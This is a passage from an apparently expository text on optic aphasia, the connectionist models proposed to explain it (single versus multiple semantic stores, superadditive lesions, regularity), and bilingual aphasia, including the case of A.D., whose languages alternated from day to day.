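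Lambon Ralph and Howard tested whether this could produce a large difference. They built a small artificial neural network with one set of 480 units for meaning, and taught it 50 concepts in five categories. Each concept had a random "word" pattern and a "picture" pattern that imperfectly copied part of its meaning. They then disabled some of the meaning units. With slight damage, the network did about equally well from words and pictures, but with heavier damage it did considerably better from pictures, even though the connections from both to meaning were intact.

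Pictures and words also led to different mistakes. With 75% of the meaning units disabled, every mistake from a picture was another member of the right category, compared with only 32% of mistakes from words. A patient with such damage could look at a picture of a zebra and say sensible things about animals of that sort without knowing which animal it was.

The simulation suggests that asking only about facts that no picture shows, such as where an animal lives, would not be enough to answer the objection. Pictures also helped the network recover parts of the meaning that the picture patterns did not copy, because the parts it had recovered helped it recover the rest.

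The simulation alone does not explain why TOB had so much more trouble with living things. The damage would also have to fall mainly on knowledge of living things, which does happen. Shelton and Caramazza report that the patient J.B.R. identified or defined 45 of 48 non-living things but only 2 of 48 living ones. Such damage, combined with the advantage of pictures over words, could produce TOB's pattern. TOB is therefore weaker evidence for a broken connection than the original result suggests, which is why researchers still disagree about what the case implies about the number of stores.

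Closer testing of other patients also favours partial loss of the knowledge itself. RM did very badly at matching related things, even with pictures, and could say little or nothing about some real foods, including aubergine and gnocchi. In *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, every patient had some difficulty with both written words and pictures except CW, who had none with pictures.

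A loss that begins with words may later affect more than words. Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues (*Verbal and non-verbal semantic impairment*, 2007) examined a 66-year-old woman twice as her disorder progressed from fluent progressive aphasia to semantic dementia. *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment* describes a similar course, in which patients first have trouble naming and understanding single words and may later fail to recognise objects and faces. This could mean that the disease spreads to new areas, or that a single store of knowledge is failing from the start and the damage shows first in words.

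### Naming without much knowledge

Some people show roughly the reverse of optic aphasia. *Nonoptic aphasia* (Shuren, Geldmacher and Heilman, 1993) describes three people with Alzheimer's disease who could still name what they saw, but who said very little spontaneously and did badly when asked to list words. The researchers examined one of them extensively and found that semantic knowledge was also impaired.

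They concluded that two routes lead from a seen object to its name. The usual one goes through meaning, and the other goes directly from the stored visual shape to the word. If the direct route survives, a person could name a hammer without knowing much about hammers, much as people can read a foreign word aloud without understanding it.

A less dramatic explanation is that listing words requires a person to search her memory without help, while an object in front of her narrows the search to one word. That could explain the difference between the two tasks, though not the loss of semantic knowledge. Naming may also need less knowledge than a thorough semantic test does, so a patient who has forgotten what giraffes eat could still recognise one by its neck and name it.

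A direct route from picture to name also does not seem to help most people with Alzheimer's disease. Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested ten patients twice, about 16 months apart on average, and their naming scores fell from about 37 to 27 out of 48. The researchers paired each picture a patient could no longer name with one the same patient could still name, then compared the patient's definitions of the two words. The definitions had lost more information for the things the patient could no longer name. If people could easily use a direct route, naming should not depend so closely on what they still know. Shuren and colleagues' patients may be real exceptions, but they do not show how naming normally works.

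### Hidden sensory damage and unequal tests

Researchers have doubted many of these cases for decades. *Semantic systems or system?* (1988) reviewed the naming disorders limited to one sense and found only equivocal support for separate systems of meaning. In *Convergence of heteromodal lexical retrieval in the lateral prefrontal cortex*, Aabedi, Kakaizada and colleagues (2021) questioned whether earlier work had even established that the patients' senses were intact.

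Researchers tested 53 people with tumours in the language-dominant hemisphere. Each person named things from pictures and from spoken descriptions. People who did badly on one test tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of 0.80. For 48 of them, the researchers mapped where damage was associated with low scores. They found one area in the left frontal lobe for each test, and the area for pictures lay entirely inside the area for descriptions.

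Aabedi and colleagues take this as evidence that people find words in the same way whether they start from a picture or speech. They argue that contrary reports, including those of optic and tactile aphasia, come from single cases and small series that nobody has confirmed in large groups with this kind of mapping. Without such mapping, they say, researchers cannot rule out damage to the areas that process sight, sound or touch. Their example is a 2009 study by Hamberger and Seidel, in which 14 patients with disorders of the front of the temporal lobe had trouble naming from descriptions but not from pictures. Only five of them had structural damage. Hamberger and Seidel included the other nine because of where their seizures began, and seizures can disturb distant parts of the brain, including those used for hearing.

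The warning about hidden sensory damage is reasonable, but the tumour study is not good evidence against the disorders themselves. Its conclusions cover the frontal lobe, the front of the temporal lobe and, further back, the angular gyrus, but not the left occipital lobe or the splenium, where strokes cause optic aphasia. Most of the patients also had little difficulty with either test, averaging 3.84 out of 4 for pictures and 3.62 for descriptions. A shared area for finding words is also what one would expect if tactile aphasia results from a break somewhere before that area. Finally, a strong correlation across 53 people does not rule out a rare patient like R.G.

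Lambon Ralph and Howard know of only two patients who, unlike TOB, understood words relatively well but pictures badly. Both had problems with visual perception and may simply have seen the pictures poorly, which weakens the case that TOB's pattern of loss can occur in reverse.

To make a convincing case for a loss beyond perception, an examiner would therefore need to show several things:

- The patient perceives the input normally. For touch, she might match felt shapes and textures without having to name them. A score merely above chance is not enough.
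- The difference between routes is not just a difference in difficulty. The examiner should use the same items for each route and compare the gap with that of healthy people. Naming a real object in the hand may be easier than naming a drawing, since the object provides more information.
- If the claim is that only naming has failed, the patient recognises the thing in detail. Miming and sorting into broad categories are too easy.

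The last requirement is especially hard to meet. Shelton and Caramazza describe D.H.Y., who named 2 of 47 things by sight and 44 of 47 by touch, and passed the usual tests of recognition by sight. She seemed to have lost only the path from sight to names. But when Hillis and Caramazza asked more detailed questions about pictures, such as whether an animal was edible, she scored between 50% and 88%, depending on the test. She scored normally on the same tests when she did not have to rely on sight.

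## One store of knowledge or several: the explanations of optic aphasia

Some researchers have taken patients like D.H.Y. as evidence that the brain has several stores of knowledge, while others think one is enough. The disagreement arose because the simplest account of how people name things cannot explain optic aphasia.

### Why no single cut is enough

In the simplest account, a person who sees an object first retrieves its meaning, then uses that meaning to retrieve its name. Touch and spoken descriptions lead to the same store of meanings, which people also use to produce gestures. Farah, in *Visual Agnosia*, looked for a place in this sequence where damage would cause optic aphasia and found none.

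If a stroke cuts the path from vision to meaning, the patient has agnosia. She cannot recognize objects by sight, so she cannot name them, mime their use or sort them with related things. If the stroke instead cuts the path from meaning to words, she has anomia. She can mime the use of what she sees, but she cannot name objects by sight or touch, because both depend on that path. Damage to the store of knowledge itself would harm every route.

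| Where the damage is | Naming by sight | Miming or sorting by sight | Naming by touch or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Path from vision to meaning | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Store of meaning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Path from meaning to words | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Word forms or speech | Fails | Works | Fails |
| **Optic aphasia** | Fails | Works | Works |

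Freund's idea that a stroke cuts visual information off from the language areas leaves open where the patient retrieves meaning in the chain from seeing to naming. A cut before that point should cause agnosia, and a cut after it should cause anomia. To explain optic aphasia, a theorist has to add a store or a path to the chain, assume more than one lesion, or deny that these patients fully recognise what they see.

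### A visual store and a verbal store

Beauvois proposed two stores of knowledge, visual semantics and verbal semantics, which the stroke disconnects but leaves intact. Farah notes that Beauvois never defined the terms explicitly. Beauvois seems to have meant that visual semantics holds knowledge of how things look, and verbal semantics holds verbal associations and abstract facts. A patient who sees a hammer could then reach her visual knowledge of hammers but not the verbal knowledge that leads to its name. If she heard a hammer described, she would reach the verbal store without needing the broken link.

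The theory explains the patient with "optic aphasia for colours" well, but it explains optic aphasia for objects less well. Many patients with optic aphasia can match a button with a zip, which look nothing alike but do the same job. They can also sort pictures into broad categories whose members look quite different from one another. A store that held only the appearance of things would not be enough for either task.

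Beauvois's supporters could propose that the visual store also includes what things are for and what kinds of things they are. But then the brain would need a nearly complete copy of its general knowledge for each sense, which Farah finds as ad hoc as adding a path just to explain the disorder. McGuire and Plaut add that the brain would have to learn about each object several times and somehow keep the copies consistent.

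McGuire and Plaut also object that a single lesion between the two stores would leave miming and naming by touch intact, while real patients usually have some trouble with both, so the theory would need three lesions. This objection seems weaker, since strokes are often large and irregular. McGuire and Plaut also suggest that some patients may have mild extra damage, to account for errors in naming by touch that their own theory fails to explain.

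Tim Shallice defended separate stores in 1987. Three years later, Caramazza, Hillis, Rapp and Romani argued that the idea of "multiple semantics" was confused. Shallice replied in *Multiple semantics* (1993) that they were forcing the discussion into too rigid a framework, and that their own single-store theory was not methodologically superior. The dispute is hard to settle partly because stores can differ in what they contain or in which sense reaches them. Beauvois's original version, which divides knowledge by content, cannot explain the button and the zip, and the enlarged version can explain them only by duplicating knowledge.

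### A store in each hemisphere

Coslett and Saffran also proposed two stores, but divided them by hemisphere. In most of these patients, visual information first reaches the right hemisphere. If the splenium is damaged, that information may reach a store of meaning there but not the one in the left hemisphere. The right-hemisphere store would let the patient sort pictures and recognise objects, but it would have little access to spoken words. Information from touch and speech could still reach the left-hemisphere store and, through it, the object's name.

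Unlike Beauvois's theory, this one is supported by separate evidence about what the right hemisphere can do. The right hemisphere seems to draw coarser distinctions of meaning than the left. This would explain why patients can tell furniture from vehicles but have trouble with finer distinctions, and why their wrong names are often related to the correct ones.

Coslett and Saffran also found that their patients could match spoken nouns to printed ones, but not grammatical words or made-up words. The patients paid little attention to prefixes and suffixes, and could barely convert print to sound. Researchers had already described this pattern in right-hemisphere reading, so it is good evidence that these patients were interpreting what they saw with the right hemisphere, though other patients may not be.

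Luzzatti and colleagues combined the two ways of dividing knowledge. In their model, both hemispheres have visual semantics, but verbal semantics is mostly in the left. Optic aphasia results when visual semantics in the right hemisphere is disconnected from verbal semantics in the left.

The loss of contact can't be total, at least in most patients. Jules F named nearly three quarters of what he saw, and even wrong answers tend to be related to the object. Veronelli and colleagues suggest that in AA some information about meaning still crossed through the anterior commissure, a bundle of fibres that joins the front parts of the two temporal lobes. They speculate that this information was too weak or too vague to pick out one word from its competitors.

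That could explain why AA did much better when she heard a noun and had to choose the matching picture, getting 38 of 40 right on one such test. The spoken word would activate its own meaning in the left hemisphere, which might be enough when combined with the weak information from the right hemisphere. That weak information could also explain why she mimed so few of the objects she saw. Veronelli and colleagues have added to Luzzatti's model a "semantic hub" shared by all the senses, so even this version no longer keeps the stores entirely separate.

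### One store that vision reaches poorly

Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, used the case of D.H.Y. to argue against both kinds of separate store. She passed the tests that other researchers had taken as evidence for an intact visual or right-hemisphere store, but did far worse on more detailed questions. Hillis and Caramazza concluded that she had a single store of meaning and an intact record of what things look like, but could not get from an object's appearance to its complete meaning.

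This is a strong objection to the claim that the visual store is intact. It is much weaker against Coslett and Saffran's account, because they expect right-hemisphere knowledge to be coarse. A patient who uses a coarse store and a patient who gets only coarse information from a detailed store would give similar answers.

Riddoch and Humphreys had reached a similar conclusion about JB and called the disorder "semantic access agnosia". In one test, which Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon describe in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, JB saw three objects, such as a hammer, a nail and a spanner, and had to choose the two that people would use together. He did poorly, but he made hardly any mistakes when he heard the objects' names instead. So he had the knowledge but could not get to it from sight.

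Partial knowledge would often be enough for sorting but not for naming, because a name has to distinguish a hammer from every other tool. It is harder to explain how patients with poor access to meaning can mime so well.

Riddoch and Humphreys replied that gestures are less precise than names, and that an object's shape often suggests what to do with it. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities for action "affordances". A cup has a hollow to hold liquid and a handle to grip, so a person could work out how to use it without knowing what it was.

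Farah thinks an object's shape is not nearly enough to show how it is used. A needle looks like a toothpick and a bowl looks like a helmet, but people use the objects in each pair very differently. Vague gestures do not explain Jules F's case either, since his wrong names, such as "hat" for a boot, would have called for quite different gestures from the correct ones he made.

She is right about shape alone, but Hillis and Caramazza propose that patients combine shape with whatever partial knowledge they can still reach. A bowl may look like a helmet, but someone who knew only that it belonged in a kitchen would probably not mime putting it on her head. It is less clear that combining the two could produce perfect miming over a large set of pictures.

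### A direct path from sight to action

Humphreys and colleagues suggest another explanation for good miming, which is a direct path from an object's stored shape to the action that goes with it. If a stroke damages the path from vision to meaning, the direct path can still guide the hands.

Their evidence comes partly from visual apraxia, which is roughly the reverse of optic aphasia. Patients with visual apraxia recognise the objects they see, and some can name them, but they cannot show how to use them. They may make the right gesture when they hear the object's name, so their problem is specific to getting from sight to action.

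Humphreys and colleagues built a small artificial neural network, the Naming and Action Model, with both a direct path to action and a path through meaning. Damaging the connections from vision to meaning impaired naming more than action, as in optic aphasia, while damaging the direct path impaired action more, as in visual apraxia.

Patients might instead be working out the gestures by deliberate reasoning, which healthy people do not need. Timing patients would not settle the question, because such reasoning would probably be slow and the damaged network was also slow to select an action. Rumiati and Humphreys therefore tested healthy people under time pressure. When they responded to an object they saw, they tended to make gestures that suited its shape but not its identity, such as pretending to write with a knife. When they responded to a written or spoken word, they made more errors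 of meaning.

People in a hurry probably aren't reasoning step by step, so the result supports a fast path from shape to action. It doesn't show that patients with optic aphasia rely on that path. The path also wouldn't help them group a button with a zip, which requires some knowledge of meaning.

### A direct path from sight to names

Ratcliff and Newcombe proposed in 1982 that healthy people use two paths at once to name what they see, one through meaning and one directly from the visual form to the name. In their theory, optic aphasia results from losing the direct path. The path through meaning survives, so the patient can still recognise objects, mime their use and name them by touch, but naming by sight becomes unreliable without the direct path as a backup. Davidoff and De Bleser later developed the idea.

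Farah's main objection is that there is no other evidence for such a path. The few people with Alzheimer's disease who named objects despite poor semantic knowledge are at best weak evidence for it.

The theory also has to explain why the path through meaning needs a backup for sight but not for descriptions. Jules F rarely failed to name things from descriptions, so his path from meaning to words was evidently reliable. If he also understood what he saw, that path should have been enough to name it. Ratcliff and Newcombe could reply that the meaning people get from vision is often too vague to pick out a name, but that would bring their theory close to the one in which vision has poor access to a single store of knowledge.

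### Two small lesions

Farah proposed in 1990 that the simple chain might be right after all, and that patients have two partial lesions, one in the path from vision to meaning and the other in the path from meaning to words. Miming by sight uses only the first path and naming by touch only the second, but naming by sight uses both. If the combined effect of the lesions is greater than the sum of their separate effects, which Farah calls superadditive, a patient could have serious trouble only with naming what she sees.

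Mozer, Sitton and Farah, in *A Superadditive-Impairment Theory of Optic Aphasia*, tested this with a neural network in 1997. Like a language model, it consisted of simple units with adjustable connections, but it was tiny. It had four pathways:

- from vision to meaning
- from sound to meaning
- from meaning to names
- from meaning to gestures

The researchers invented 200 objects and gave each one separate patterns for its appearance, sound, meaning, name and gesture. Each pattern was a list of 200 numbers, each either −1 or +1. The meanings formed 50 groups of four similar ones.

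Every pathway worked in two stages. A mapping network made a quick guess at the right pattern, and a clean-up network then gradually pulled the guess towards one of the patterns it had stored. The mapping networks made small mistakes even before any damage, so the pathways always needed some cleaning up. In simplified form, the output *s* of a pathway at each moment was

*s* = *d* × *e* + (1 − *d*) × Σ *a*ⱼ*m*ⱼ

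where *e* is the quick guess and the *m*ⱼ are the stored patterns. The weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1 and are largest for the stored patterns closest to the current output. While the guess is still changing, *d* is near 1, and the pathway mostly passes the guess on. As the guess settles, *d* falls towards 0, and the stored patterns take over.

The researchers then removed a random 30% of the connections from the mapping networks between vision and meaning and between meaning and names, leaving the clean-up networks intact. They did this 30 times to create 30 simulated patients, and tested each on all 200 objects.

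| Task | Damaged pathways | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gesturing from sound | None | 0.0% |
| Naming from sound | Meaning to names | 0.5% |
| Gesturing on sight | Vision to meaning | 8.7% |
| Naming on sight | Both | 36.8% |

If the two lesions had acted independently, the network would have named an object correctly on sight whenever neither damaged pathway failed. The probability of that is 0.913 × 0.995, or about 0.908, which gives an error rate of 9.2%. The actual error rate was four times as high.

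The extra errors arise because the pathways overlap in time. For example, if a clean-up network could repair up to ten wrong numbers in a pattern, and each lesion caused about seven, either lesion alone would do no lasting harm. But if the two sets of errors arrived together, there would be fourteen, and the network might settle on the wrong pattern.

The network can reach the correct meaning and still produce the wrong name because the naming pathway starts work before the network has finished cleaning up the meaning, using whatever version is available. Damage to the path from vision slows the clean-up, so the naming pathway receives a faulty meaning for longer and adds its own errors. By the time the correct meaning arrives, the output may already be close to the wrong name. The clean-up network then keeps pulling the output towards that name.

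Mozer's lecture slides, *Computational Modeling of Human Cognition*, give two conditions under which the extra errors would disappear: each pathway waits for the previous one to finish, or a pathway's output depends only on its current input and not on its own earlier state. Mozer and colleagues reject the first, arguing that pathways in the cortex do not run one after another and that passing on partial results saves time in a healthy brain. They reject the second, arguing that a pathway cannot clean up a noisy pattern if it follows every change in its input.

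The network also made the kinds of mistake that patients with optic aphasia make. It produced many more related names than expected by chance, because a slightly wrong meaning is usually closest to that of one of the three relatives. It also often repeated earlier answers, because the researchers had made recently used patterns attract the output more strongly. This helps an undamaged network name repeated objects but causes errors in a damaged one. The network confused objects that merely looked alike about as often as expected by chance.

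These results are more impressive than the 36.8% figure, because the researchers chose to report the 30% lesion partly for its rate of naming errors, which fell in the 30% to 40% range typical of patients. They did not choose the lesion's size to produce the kinds of mistake patients make, although they did design the network so that it could repeat itself.

They also predicted that patients would do worse at miming by sight than at naming from sound or description when the tasks are equally hard. The two lesions were the same size, but gesturing on sight suffered more than naming from sound, because errors early in the chain can disrupt every later stage. AA's results fit this prediction and Jules F's do not, but nobody matched the difficulty of their tasks.

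Farah finds some support for the theory in an experiment that Bisiach published in 1966. People with anomia named full-colour paintings best, line drawings less well, and line drawings with stray marks worst. Picture quality also affected recognition, but not enough to explain the whole difference in naming. Farah suggests that the poor pictures simulated the second lesion in people who had only one.

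The experiment shows that a visual problem and a naming problem can combine. If poor pictures can turn anomia into something like optic aphasia, they should also make real optic aphasia worse. But Farah reports that patients with optic aphasia name drawings about as well as real objects. Her theory would have to explain why damage between vision and meaning adds to a naming problem while a poor drawing adds so little.

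One attraction of the theory is that it explains three disorders by damage to the same two paths. Severe damage to the path from vision to meaning produces agnosia, severe damage to the path from meaning to names produces anomia, and moderate damage to both produces optic aphasia. The theory can also account for patients who move from agnosia to optic aphasia, as the first path recovers before the second.

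### Regular and arbitrary connections

McGuire and Plaut showed that a single lesion in one shared store can harm naming much more than gesturing. They attribute the difference to how regular the relationship is between each task's input and output.

Things that look alike often have similar uses. Most hollow things with handles are for drinking or pouring, so a person who sees one imperfectly can still make a reasonable guess at what to do with it. But things that look alike don't tend to have similar names. "Cup" and "mug" sound nothing alike, so a small mistake about the object can lead to a completely different word.

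To test the effect of regularity alone, McGuire and Plaut trained a network with 20 input units, 40 units in the middle and 20 output units on two tasks. In the regular task, the network had to reproduce each of 100 random input patterns exactly. In the arbitrary task, it had to produce an unrelated output pattern for each input. It learned the regular task after 50 rounds of training and the arbitrary one after 392.

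They then removed some of the connections from the input units. With 1% gone, the network still did the regular task perfectly but got only 78% of the arbitrary patterns right. With 10% gone, it scored 87% on the regular task and 3.7% on the arbitrary one. A small loss tends to have a small effect on the regular task because each output unit depends on a single input unit, whereas in the arbitrary task each depends on the whole input pattern, and losing any part of it can spoil the answer.

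This contrast was deliberately extreme, and the network learned the two tasks separately. The result shows how much regularity can matter, but the network does not simulate a patient.

McGuire and Plaut's second network came closer. It had inputs for vision and touch, outputs for action and naming, and 500 units for meaning that all four shared. They taught it 100 objects in ten categories. Objects in the same visual category also had similar actions, but their names were arbitrary, and touch was arbitrarily related to both actions and names.

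When the researchers removed connections between vision and meaning, the network lost naming by sight sooner than gesturing by sight. Naming by touch was unaffected. With 6% of the connections gone, the network got 77% of gestures and 42% of names right, close to JB's 75% and 46%. With 4% gone, it got 93% and 76% right, not far from Jules F.'s scores.

The damaged network was also much better at telling categories apart than at judging similarity within them. Given two objects from one category and one from another, it picked the odd one out more than 99% of the time, even with 20% of its connections gone. When all three objects came from the same category, it matched the undamaged network's choice only 58% of the time after losing 1% of its connections. JB had a similar weakness, but his error rate was only about 8% on a task that needed fine visual distinctions. McGuire and Plaut attribute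 the network's exaggerated gap to their artificial objects, which were too much alike within each category.

The network failed to match some patients. Coslett and Saffran described a patient who made correct gestures for half of the objects shown but could not name any of them. With a 10% lesion, the network gestured correctly for 48% of the objects, close to the patient's score, but still named 15%. With a 20% lesion, it named only 3%, but its score for gestures fell to 16%. The network also could not reproduce some errors that Jules F made when naming by touch, because damage to the connections from vision could not affect touch.

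McGuire and Plaut concluded that regularity is an important part of the explanation but perhaps not all of it. Their theory could be tested with tasks whose answers are not words. If patients have trouble with names because names are arbitrary, they should also have trouble learning or remembering an arbitrary gesture for each object they see. If the problem is specific to words, they should do better with such gestures than with names.

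### Specialisation by degrees

Plaut (2002), in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*, gave the units in this kind of network positions and made training favour links between units that were close together. The network still had one store of meaning.

As a result, different parts of the store became somewhat specialized. A unit close to both the visual input and the output for names would tend to contribute more to naming by sight than a distant unit would. But all the units could still take part in every task, and no boundary separated a visual store from a verbal one.

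In Plaut's network, damaging the connections from vision to the part of the store near the output for names harmed naming by sight far more than gesturing by sight or naming by touch. Plaut reports that the network, unlike McGuire and Plaut's earlier one, matched patients across the full range of severity. The match depended on regularity as well as position.

The network was also better at naming the action that goes with an object than at naming the object, because its representation of the action helped it produce the action's name. Some patients with optic aphasia have the same advantage, and one patient mentioned earlier named tools better when someone was using them. AA did not show this advantage on a test with drawings, where she named 23 of 30 objects and 20 of 28 actions. However, the test showed her the actions themselves and did not ask her to name the action that goes with an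 object, so her result does not directly contradict Plaut.

Plaut's account is a compromise between the two sides. A single lesion can cause optic aphasia, as Beauvois thought, but there is only one store, as Hillis and Caramazza thought. The location of the damage also matters, which it did not in McGuire and Plaut's network, where every part of the store was equivalent. A simulation cannot show whether the brain's store is organised this way.

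### From patterns of loss to the structure of the mind

The older theories treat the mind as a set of parts with paths between them, and assume that damage can remove one part while leaving the others working as before. If so, a patient who has lost one ability but not another shows where the parts divide. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes this as the traditional view of what brain damage can reveal.

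Humphreys and colleagues split the reasoning into two assumptions. Modularity is the assumption that a task consists of separate processes, and that a damaged mind is simply a normal one with something missing. Transparency is the assumption that a patient's symptoms directly reflect either the damaged process or a normal process that still works. If a patient invents a new way to solve a problem, her success may be weak evidence of how healthy people solve it.

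These assumptions have been useful. Some people with reading disorders can read irregular words such as "yacht" but not made-up words, and others show the opposite pattern. Humphreys and colleagues still count such cases among the strongest evidence about normal reading. The cases have been hard to explain with networks that have only one path from print to sound.

Visual apraxia shows how the assumptions can fail, because a lesion can change how the working parts affect each other as well as removing something. A patient may recognise a hammer and mime hammering when she hears the word, yet be unable to mime it when she sees the hammer. Losing the direct path from sight to action should not be enough to cause this, since she could still get from the seen hammer to its meaning and from there to the action. In the Naming and Action Model, the damaged direct path sent noise to the action units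 and disrupted the correct signal from meaning. When the network received only a word, the direct path was inactive and the action came out correctly.

Optic aphasia and visual apraxia form a double dissociation, but this does not necessarily mean that names and actions have separate paths from vision. Regularity alone cannot explain both disorders, because it makes gesturing less vulnerable to damage than naming. But the network built by Mozer and colleagues, which has one store and no direct paths, could probably produce both with different pairs of lesions. Moderate damage to its paths from vision to meaning and from meaning to gestures should mainly affect gesturing on sight.

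In *Superadditive Effects of Multiple Lesions in a Connectionist Architecture*, Sitton, Mozer and Farah (2000) propose multiple lesions as a general alternative to assuming a specialised component for every unusual deficit. Mozer suggests that multiple lesions might explain why some patients ignore one side of faces but not of other things. A mild problem with attention to one side and a mild problem with faces might together cause this, without a separate system for attending to the sides of faces.

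If researchers can always add another lesion, a single store can explain almost any pattern of loss. They would need separate evidence for each lesion, which they could get by making each simple task harder until the hidden weakness appeared. Researchers who add another store should also have separate evidence for it.

Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is only an existence proof. The same is true of the other simulations. They show that a system with one store of meaning can lose the names of seen objects while keeping most of its other abilities, so optic aphasia alone does not establish that there are several stores. They do not show that the brain has only one, and Coslett and Saffran's evidence about reading still gives some reason to think that the right hemisphere has knowledge of its own.

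## Bilingual speakers who lose the use of one language

After a stroke or a head injury, some people who speak two languages can use only one of them. A speaker of French and Arabic, for example, may recognise a hammer and name it in French but not in Arabic. In a very few people, the missing language comes back the next day and they lose the other one.

### Patterns of recovery

Aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, usually affects all of a person's languages. The neurolinguist Michel Paradis sorted 132 cases from 1990 to 1999 by how the languages were impaired and recovered. Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019) give his figures in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?*

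| Pattern | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The languages suffer equally and return at the same rate | 81 (61%) |
| Differential | One language suffers more than the other, compared with how well the person spoke each before | 24 (18%) |
| Blended | The person mixes the languages without meaning to | 12 (9%) |
| Selective | One language does not return | 9 (7%) |
| Successive | One language starts to return only when the other has recovered as far as it will | 6 (5%) |

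These five patterns account for all 132 cases, so the review apparently includes no cases of antagonistic recovery, in which one language gets worse as another gets better. In alternate antagonism, the language that gets better and the one that gets worse repeatedly switch.

The figure for parallel recovery may be too high for bilingual people in general. Kuzmina and colleagues note that 99 of the 132 patients came from two studies of people who had learned both languages early, Spanish and either Catalan or Galician, and mostly spoke them about equally well. Even so, *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology* (Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, 2026) describes parallel recovery as the most commonly reported pattern.

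### The first language or the most familiar one

Two rules from nineteenth-century France predict which language a bilingual person will keep best after brain damage. Théodule Ribot thought that old memories resist damage better than recent ones, which implies that she will keep her first language best. Albert Pitres thought she would keep the language she knew best at the time of the injury, regardless of when she learned it. For many people the two rules give the same prediction, because their first language is also their most familiar one.

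Kuzmina and colleagues tested both rules on 119 people with aphasia after a stroke. For each person, they divided the share of correct answers in the first language by the share in the second. The ratio averaged 1.10, so people did about 10% better in their first language. The advantage came from the 75 people who had learned their second language at seven or later, whose ratio was 1.16. The 44 who had learned it earlier did equally well in both.

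The most useful people for comparing the rules are those for whom the rules give different predictions, such as the 24 who had used their second language more than their first before the stroke. Their ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to favour either rule. The 13 who had learned their second language before they were seven did better in it, with a ratio of 0.86, as Pitres would expect. The other 11 did about equally well in both languages. The groups are small, but it looks as if frequent use can make a language learned late as strong as the first, but not stronger. Whether the two languages were related made no measurable difference.

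None of the studies had formal tests of how well the patients had spoken each language before the stroke. Late learners who had considered themselves equally good in both still did 9% better in their first language, which suggests that the stroke did more harm to the second. But people can misjudge how well they speak a language, and the 9% gap could have existed before the stroke. The evidence for Ribot's rule is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

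### A.D., who changed languages overnight

In some bilingual people with aphasia, the better language changes from one day to the next. An average over many patients, each tested once, cannot show this. In 1982 Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi described two such patients. One was A.D., a 48-year-old nun fluent in French and Arabic. She injured the left side of her brain in a moped accident in Morocco and at first could not speak at all.

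François Grosjean retells the case in a passage quoted in Languagehat's *IF THIS IS TUESDAY, I MUST BE SPEAKING ARABIC*. Four days after the accident, A.D. could say a few words of Arabic but no French. Two weeks later she spoke French quite fluently. The next day her French was extremely poor and her Arabic was fluent, and the day after that her French was fluent again and her Arabic was poor. She understood both languages well and could repeat words in both.

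Even more strangely, she translated better into the language she had trouble speaking that day than into the one she spoke well. On a day when she could not describe a picture in French, she translated Arabic words and sentences into French with only some small mistakes in the articles. The next day, when her French was back and her Arabic was poor, she could translate into French only two of six Arabic sentences that she had managed the day before.

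A table of routes for a day when she spoke Arabic would look roughly like this:

| Way of asking | Answer in French | Answer in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Show a picture | Fails | Works |
| Say a French word | Works (repeating) | Fails (translating) |
| Say an Arabic word | Works (translating) | Works (repeating) |

On a day when she spoke French, the entries for naming pictures and for translating would be reversed.

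The pattern was not always this clear. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020) list her results by day in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*, and the reversal in translation comes from two consecutive days. About a week later, she translated very poorly in both directions. Two weeks after that, she translated well into Arabic and poorly into French, which is not paradoxical because her Arabic was then at least as good as her French.

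The other patient was a Canadian man who spoke French and English and had had brain surgery. Which language he spoke better changed from week to week. In the third week his English was at least as good as his French, yet he translated excellently into French and very poorly into English. By the fourth week he spoke both equally well and could translate in both directions.

He could also translate the French words for "ceiling", "door" and "window" into English, even though he could not point to these things in the room. People may therefore be able to translate some words without using their meaning. If A.D. did this too, it would help explain how she could say French words that she could not find when looking at a picture, but not why she failed to translate into Arabic on a day when she spoke it fluently.

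### Why the words cannot have been destroyed

Pitres suggested in 1895 that an injury may inhibit a language, temporarily or permanently, without destroying it. Some researchers once thought that a stroke could spare one language and not another because each had its own place in the cortex. Paradis, in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain*, argues that alternate antagonism rules out this explanation. If a patient could not speak Arabic on Monday because the injury had destroyed the tissue that held it, she could not have spoken it on Tuesday.

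A.D.'s loss of French was an access failure. On the same days that she could not speak French, she understood it, repeated French words and produced French sentences when she heard Arabic ones, so the words and much of the grammar must have been in working order. She could not get to them from a picture or from her own thoughts. Her translations answer most of the objection that the tissue for French stopped working for a day, perhaps because of swelling, and then started again. The objection has some support from the Canadian man, whose languages stopped alternating once the swelling from his operation had gone down.

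However, the examiners tested only A.D.'s use of language, by asking her to name, describe, repeat and translate. She presumably knew as much about hammers on her French days as on her Arabic days. Her case therefore does not show whether someone can know a fact in one language and be unable to recall it in another, which is what experimenters test in language models.

Paradis also mentions languages that came back by themselves after several months. These slower recoveries are weaker evidence, because in that time a patient might relearn part of what she had lost, or healthy tissue might take over the work of damaged tissue.

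If a language never comes back, recovery can't serve as evidence that the speaker retained it. *Paradoxical recovery in a bilingual patient with aphasia after right capsuloputaminal infarction* (2007) describes a woman whose mother tongue was Galician. After a stroke she spoke fluently in Spanish, which she had used less, but not in Galician, and this had not changed 16 months later. She still understood both languages, so she must have kept much of her Galician. But she had trouble repeating Galician words, whereas A.D. could repeat words in both languages. The stroke may therefore have destroyed something she needed for speaking Galician but not for understanding it.

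### Raised thresholds

Paradis proposed the activation threshold hypothesis to explain how a person can have a language and be unable to speak it. A word's threshold is the number of nerve impulses needed to activate it. Each use lowers the threshold, which then slowly rises again until the next use. A word the speaker has not used for years is therefore hard to find.

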